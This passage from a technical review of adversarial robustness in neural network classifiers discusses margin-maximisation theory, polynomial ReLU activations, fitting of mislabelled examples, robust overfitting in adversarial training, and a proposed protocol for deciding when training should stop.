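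Simulations show the same behaviour at realistic sizes. Li and colleagues found averaging after 100 steps in 3,072 dimensions, and Min and Vidal found it after 200,000 epochs in 1,000 dimensions. Both simulations used ten clusters and started from very small weights.

### Are these changes too large to count?

Haldar and colleagues reply that the attack in Frei and colleagues' theorem is about as strong as the signal. They argue that a person would notice such a change, so the theorem has little bearing on the imperceptible changes that make adversarial examples surprising. They still expect a converged classifier to withstand imperceptible changes once the data have no unused dimensions.

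The reply is persuasive when there are few clusters. With ten, the attack is about a third as long as a cluster centre, and a robust network would improve on that by a factor of only 2.2. The reply becomes less persuasive as the number of clusters, k, grows, because the attack shrinks relative to the signal in proportion to 1/√k.

With pixel values from 0 to 1, a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14 after its average colour is subtracted. If the whole image counts as its cluster's signal, a rough calculation shows that an averaging network would need about 65 clusters to be fragile to changes of length 1.74, the most that the usual ℓ∞ limit allows, and nearly 800 to be fragile at the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Fewer would be enough if only part of each image identified its cluster. Nobody knows how many such clusters a deep network effectively averages on real photographs, so it is unclear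 whether the theorems explain the observed fragility.

Haldar and colleagues are right that their theory doesn't describe this kind of fragility. The harmful change is a mixture of cluster centres, so it lies in directions where the data vary a lot and the weights have already converged. Their proposed remedy, faster learning in the low-variance directions, therefore wouldn't remove this fragility.

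### A different activation can make the end point robust

The bias towards a large parameter margin doesn't always lead to fragile networks. Min and Vidal changed the activation function so that training finds the individual clusters. Their polynomial ReLU raises a neuron's output to a power p and divides by the length of its weights to the power p − 1:

([w·x]₊)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

For an input of length 1, this equals the ordinary ReLU output times cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and the weights. With p = 3, a neuron at 60° to an input produces a quarter of its ordinary ReLU output. The network remains homogeneous, so it still tends towards KKT points, but these belong to a different margin problem.

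The extra factor changes the direction in which each neuron settles. Early in training from small weights, all the clusters that activate an ordinary ReLU neuron influence it equally, so it turns towards their average. With p = 3, the nearest cluster has the most influence, so the neuron turns towards that cluster.

It also weakens the attack that spreads a change over many clusters. With ten clusters, five in each class, a change of length 0.32 in the spread-out direction gives each of the five opposing neurons an input of 0.1. With ordinary ReLU units, these inputs would add up to 0.5, against 0.9 for the correct neuron. Cubed first, they add up to only 0.005, against 0.73. Min and Vidal prove that a network with one such neuron per cluster withstands changes of length up to almost 0.71, the best possible.

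In 2024, Min and Vidal could only conjecture that training reaches this network, although simulations supported the conjecture. Their 2025 paper, *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved that gradient flow finds an optimally robust classifier without training on adversarial examples. The proof assumes a two-layer network with a polynomial ReLU and normally distributed clusters whose centres are at right angles. The assumption that a fully converged classifier is robust is therefore correct for this architecture and data.

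The experiments on real images are encouraging but limited. Min and Vidal trained networks with one hidden layer of 500 units to tell even from odd MNIST digits. Robustness under a gradient-based ℓ∞ attack rose with p, and clean accuracy rose slightly. However, the neurons didn't learn the individual digits, so the mechanism in the theory can't fully explain the gain in robustness. In another test, on Caltech256 objects, they classified features from a pretrained network, so the result doesn't show what the new activation would do throughout a deep network.

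More detailed labels can have a similar effect without changing the activation. Li and colleagues prove that if the network learns to predict the cluster instead of the class, its neurons separate the clusters, and adding up the cluster probabilities gives an optimally robust classifier for the original two classes. The labels alone don't guarantee this, because a fragile network can also predict the clusters with almost no loss. Here the bias of gradient descent helps by leading training away from that fragile network.

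To test this on images, Li and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. A ResNet-18 trained on the ten original labels was more robust at the two-group task than one trained on only the two group labels. The same was true when MNIST digits were grouped into even and odd. But ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers already train on all ten labels and have almost no robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255. If averaging causes their fragility, they must be averaging something finer than the classes, such as parts of objects or different views of them.

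### Fitting mislabelled examples

Wrong labels create another kind of fragility that convergence doesn't remove. A loss near zero means the network has fitted every training label, including the mistakes. The network therefore gives the wrong answer in a region around each mislabelled example, and any correctly labelled image within ε of that region has an adversarial example. Sanyal and colleagues made this argument in 2021.

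More training data can make the problem worse. If one label in a hundred is wrong and a cluster contains 500 training examples, the chance that all 500 labels are right is 0.7%. If the cluster is less than ε across, a single wrong label puts every image in it within ε of an input that the network labels wrongly, so robust accuracy there is zero while clean accuracy can be close to 100%. The argument is weaker for photographs, because two different photographs are usually much further apart than the ε that researchers test.

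The KKT theorems don't cover this case. Frei and colleagues assume that all examples in a cluster have the same label, and they limit the size of the training set because, with exponentially many examples, some from differently labelled clusters would lie close together. They note that any solution of the margin problem fits all the training data, including the noise.

When labels are wrong, a larger input margin can do harm. Suppose a mislabelled example is a distance δ from its nearest correctly labelled neighbour. A boundary tightly around the mislabelled example leaves the neighbour a margin of almost δ. Maximizing the smaller of the two examples' margins puts the boundary halfway between them, which cuts the neighbour's margin to δ/2 and enlarges the region where the classifier is wrong.

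## When should training stop?

The four usual stopping rules don't measure how far examples lie from the decision boundary (the margin), so they can't show whether more training would make a classifier more robust. In clean training, the margin may still be growing when all four rules would end the run. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images usually peaks and then falls, so stopping at the right time matters much more.

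### What the usual rules measure

The simplest rule is to stop when the training loss falls below a threshold. A low enough threshold guarantees that the classifier labels every training example correctly, but it is a poor guide to the size of the margin. For a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on separable data, lowering the threshold from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ only halves the gap between the classifier's margin and the maximum margin.

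A small gradient has the same weakness, because on separable data the gradient shrinks along with the loss. The size of the gradient is more informative when the loss has a minimum at finite weights. For a linear classifier, adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss guarantees such a minimum, and the distance from the current weights to it is at most the length of the gradient divided by λ. With λ = 10⁻⁴, a gradient of length 10⁻⁶ means the weights are within 0.01 of the minimum. However, the classifier at this minimum is generally not the maximum-margin classifier.

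Validation accuracy, measured on held-out examples, can show that further training is making clean predictions worse. But a correctly classified example counts the same whether it is close to the decision boundary or far from it, so the margin can grow or shrink while accuracy stays flat. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, with a standard error of about one percentage point when it is 90% on 1,000 held-out images. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) notes that in adversarial training, the checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) with the best clean accuracy is often not the one with the best robust accuracy.

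The last rule is to stop when the validation loss starts to rise, but the loss can rise without any change in the decision boundary. Suppose a two-class classifier labels 90% of the validation examples correctly, and the gap between the two logits is 2.2 on every example. Its validation loss is 0.33. If the weights then grow until every gap is 10, the loss triples to 1.0, although every prediction stays the same.

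*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits validation loss into calibration error, which comes from overconfident or underconfident probabilities, and refinement error, which remains after the best correction of those probabilities. In the example, dividing the logits by about 4.5 brings the loss back to 0.33, so the whole rise is calibration error. The two errors reached their minima at different times in a variety of models, so stopping at the lowest validation loss minimised neither. The paper recommends stopping when refinement error is lowest and fixing the calibration afterwards. One can estimate refinement error during training by refitting a simple correction. It is a better guide than the raw validation loss, but it is still measured only on clean examples.

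### The case for training on

The argument for training longer applies to clean training. The margin can keep growing after training error reaches zero, so Soudry and colleagues argue that a rising validation loss isn't in itself a reason to stop. In their long CIFAR-10 run, validation error fell slightly while validation loss rose.

But the gains in robustness are modest where the measurements are reliable, as in Lyu and Li's MNIST experiment. Haldar and colleagues report much larger gains, but they measured them with a short PGD attack, and van den Beemt and colleagues found that PGD can fail late in training.

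### Stopping early in clean training

If some training labels are wrong, a clean-trained classifier can get worse as it converges. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses normally distributed inputs with partly random labels, so even the best classifier makes mistakes. The inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, so a linear classifier can still fit every training label. Gradient descent therefore converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier for all the training labels, including the wrong ones.

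If gradient descent runs indefinitely, the expected loss on new examples provably grows without limit, and the predicted probabilities never become accurate. If it stops at the right time, both the loss and the probabilities approach the best possible values as the training set grows.

The unlimited loss comes from growth in the weights that doesn't change the classifier's answers, but early stopping also reduces the number of wrong answers. For one class of these problems, any classifier that fits all n training labels has an error rate that exceeds the lowest possible rate by at least an amount of order 1/√(ln n). Halving this lower bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 examples to 10¹². For early-stopped gradient descent, the paper's results imply that about 16 times as many examples are enough to halve the upper bound on the excess error, provided that the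 true weight vector has a fixed, finite length.

In one version of the theorem, the correct rule is to stop when the training loss falls to the level that the true weights would give. This threshold is well above zero, and it depends on the very weights that training is meant to find. The theorem therefore shows that a good stopping time exists but does not provide a way to choose it.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues also show that early stopping resembles a penalty on large weights. After t steps of size η from zero, the weight vector is within 45° of the one that minimises the loss with a penalty of strength λ = 1/(ηt), and their lengths differ by a factor of at most about 3.4. With η = 0.1, 100,000 steps correspond to λ = 10⁻⁴. The match is loose, but the penalised loss has its minimum at finite weights, so one can check whether the optimiser has reached it.

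These results are about clean errors. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, show that fitting noise also harms robustness, whatever the training method. They study regression, where the target is a number, and consider every estimator that comes within δ of each noisy training value. An attacker who can move an input by a distance r can move it onto any training point that close, where the estimator has fitted most of the noise. If the fit is exact and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the largest noise value within reach is typically about 2.7 with 100 training points nearby and about 4.0 with 10,000. More data can therefore make the estimator less robust, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. If δ is large enough to leave the noise unfitted, their lower bound no longer rules out the best possible rate.

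This kind of harm can occur even without noise. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, analyse linear regression with more dimensions than examples and no adversarial training. Gradient descent from zero converges to the shortest weight vector that fits the data. This vector has too little weight in the true direction and some unwanted weight in others. Penalising large weights worsens the first error but reduces the second. On clean inputs, both errors count equally and the penalty doesn't help. The attacks in the paper can exploit only the unwanted weights, so the penalty reduces the total error under a strong enough attack. Stopping early has a similar effect in linear regression.

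None of this proves that a classifier trained on clean data becomes less robust if training continues. The closest evidence is Wu and Yu's logistic regression on MNIST zeros and ones, where the average margin fell as the smallest margin rose.

### Robust overfitting in adversarial training

The evidence for stopping early is much stronger in adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines, while the loss on attacked training images continues to fall. They called this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the peak came shortly after the first learning rate cut at epoch 100.

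| Data | ℓ∞ limit | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

These figures come from PGD attacks, which can fail when the softmax collapses. Softmax collapse is unlikely to explain the decline, though, because a failing attack makes robust accuracy look higher.

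Choosing the best checkpoint by its test accuracy slightly overstates that accuracy, so Rice and colleagues also held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images to decide when to stop. With a ResNet-18, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint chosen by test accuracy. Weight penalties and two kinds of data augmentation, each tuned and run to the end of training, gave between 44.8% and 51.2%. Smoother learning-rate schedules didn't prevent the decline in robust accuracy, and larger networks reached higher peaks but still declined afterwards. Only early stopping combined with extra unlabelled images did clearly better, at 59.8%.

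Stopping time had also distorted comparisons between methods. TRADES had appeared substantially better than ordinary adversarial training, with a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues matched it by stopping ordinary adversarial training early, and found that the robust accuracy of TRADES fell to 49.4% when they trained it to the end.

Later work mostly attributes the decline to memorisation. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2022), Dong, Xu and colleagues argue that some attacked images lie so close to the boundary that a classifier shouldn't be fully confident about them, but the usual labels train it to be. They removed most of the overfitting by discouraging over-confident predictions. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) treats this mismatch as label noise, and reports that training on the softer probabilities of a robust "teacher"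 network reduces the problem when well tuned.

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, identified training images that may be responsible. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks using six robust training methods and evaluated each network at its peak. All 60 ResNet-18s misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images, but for the largest architecture the number was 1,559. They also prove, in a simplified two-layer model, that a network which can't represent the robust features of such examples memorises their noise instead, and that this noise eventually overwhelms what the network had learned. A teacher that is confident about these examples makes the problem worse, even if it is very robust.

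Clean validation accuracy may not reveal robust overfitting. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) proves that, for a two-layer network on structured data, adversarial training can lead to memorisation, where the network withstands attacks on training examples but not on new ones, while still classifying new clean examples well. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is worse at larger attack sizes (ε) and fairly mild at 2/255.

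### A larger robust margin can mean a worse classifier

Memorising noisy labels can't fully explain robust overfitting, because Donhauser and colleagues also found it in adversarially trained logistic regression where every label was correct. In their simulations, each of the 1,000 training inputs had 8,000 normally distributed coordinates, and its label was the sign of the first. As training continued, the robust margin (the smallest margin left after the attack) grew, but clean and robust accuracy on new examples eventually got worse.

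An ordinary attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 pushes about 8% of these inputs across the true boundary, which in effect gives them wrong labels. To rule out these wrong labels as the cause of the overfitting, the researchers also trained with attacks that don't change the first coordinate, and the overfitting remained.

A non-robust classifier can fit the training set better than the true classifier because the true classifier's smallest margin is tiny. Among 1,000 random inputs, the closest to the true boundary is typically only about 0.001 away. Putting a little weight on thousands of irrelevant coordinates can improve the fit, but an ℓ∞ attack can change all of those coordinates at once. Suppose the weight vector has length 1, with 0.99 on the first coordinate and the rest spread evenly over the other 7,999. Clean accuracy is still 95.5%. But the irrelevant weights add up to 12.6 in absolute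 value, so an attack of size 0.1 on those coordinates lowers every margin by 1.26, and robust accuracy is only about 21%. The true classifier puts no weight on those coordinates, so the attack doesn't affect it.

Donhauser and colleagues prove that a weight penalty improves robustness in the limit of many dimensions and examples, but they show the benefit of early stopping only in simulations. They also found that flipping some training labels could increase robustness by making a positive robust margin impossible. They don't recommend this, because a well-chosen penalty worked better.

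### What the same compute could buy

If the margin's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of training steps, halving it requires squaring the number of steps. A typical CIFAR-10 run of 200 epochs in batches of 128 takes about 78,000 steps. Squaring that gives 6 billion steps, or almost 16 million epochs, which would take five years at ten seconds an epoch. Doubling the run to 400 epochs would reduce the shortfall by only about 6%.

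Adversarial training is a better use of compute than a longer clean run. With a ten-step PGD attack, each training step takes about 11 times as much compute as a clean one. Clean training for 11 times as many steps would reduce the margin's shortfall by about 18%, whereas Rice and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 56.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

A faster optimiser, such as one that scales its steps by the loss, can also avoid the logarithmically slow convergence. But this only helps if clean training converges to a robust classifier, and for some networks and datasets it doesn't. Changing the objective is therefore usually the better first choice, and a very long clean run is mainly useful for studying convergence.

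### A protocol for deciding when to stop

The following procedure is a proposal based on this evidence, not an established method. It requires a target attack size ε, a single norm for measuring all distances, and a maximum number of training steps.

1. Hold out 1,000 images for validation attacks, and keep the test set for one final evaluation.
2. Save a checkpoint each time the number of steps doubles, starting at 1,000. In adversarial training, also save one after every epoch that follows a cut in the learning rate, because the peak can be brief.
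3. At each checkpoint, record clean accuracy on the validation images.
4. Record the median attack distance, which is the length of the smallest change that an attack such as FAB needs to produce a wrong answer. Count an image that the classifier already gets wrong as zero.
5. Record the share of images for which the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is exactly zero, and the share for which the loss itself is exactly zero.

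Spacing the checkpoints evenly in log time makes slow growth easier to see. Under the 1/ln t rate, the shortfall shrinks by less than 1% between steps 900,000 and 1,000,000, which would look like a plateau on a graph with a linear time axis. Eleven checkpoints cover the first million steps, and attacking 1,000 images for 100 gradient steps at each checkpoint takes about as many gradient computations as 22 epochs of CIFAR-10 training.

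The median is useful because it exceeds ε only when the attack needs a change larger than ε for at least half the images. The 25th percentile should accompany it, since training can move some examples closer to the boundary and others farther away.

For clean training at a constant learning rate, fit the median distance m to the curve

m(t) = M − c/ln t

where M is the projected limit and c is a constant. Suppose the measurements are:

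| Steps | Median distance |
|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.200 |
| 10⁵ | 0.224 |
| 10⁶ | 0.240 |

The distance is still rising, but the fit gives M = 0.32, so no amount of training would reach a target of 0.5, and reaching 0.28 would take about 10¹² steps. This projection is rough, because replacing t with 0.1t fits the three measurements almost equally well but lowers M to 0.30 and raises the estimate for 0.28 to 10¹⁶ steps. Both fits lead to the same decision. For deep networks, the curve itself is an assumption.

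Clean training should stop when the projected number of steps to reach ε exceeds the budget, or when M is below ε. Adversarial training should stop when the median distance has fallen at three checkpoints in a row after the first learning-rate cut. In either case, the checkpoint to keep is the one with the largest median distance among those with acceptable clean accuracy.

A rise in robust accuracy under PGD is unreliable if more than 1% of the images have a zero gradient or a zero loss and that share is rising too. It is also unreliable if PGD's robust accuracy at ε is higher than the share of images whose attack distance exceeds ε. The difference comes from images with a known adversarial example within ε that PGD missed. The 1% threshold is a judgement and may need adjusting.

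If many training examples also have a loss of exactly zero, rounding has distorted the training as well as the attack. The remedy is to resume training from the last unaffected checkpoint in higher precision. Van den Beemt and colleagues note that fixing absorption requires higher precision only for the loss and the gradients of the logits, while fixing underflow also requires it for the rest of the gradient calculation.
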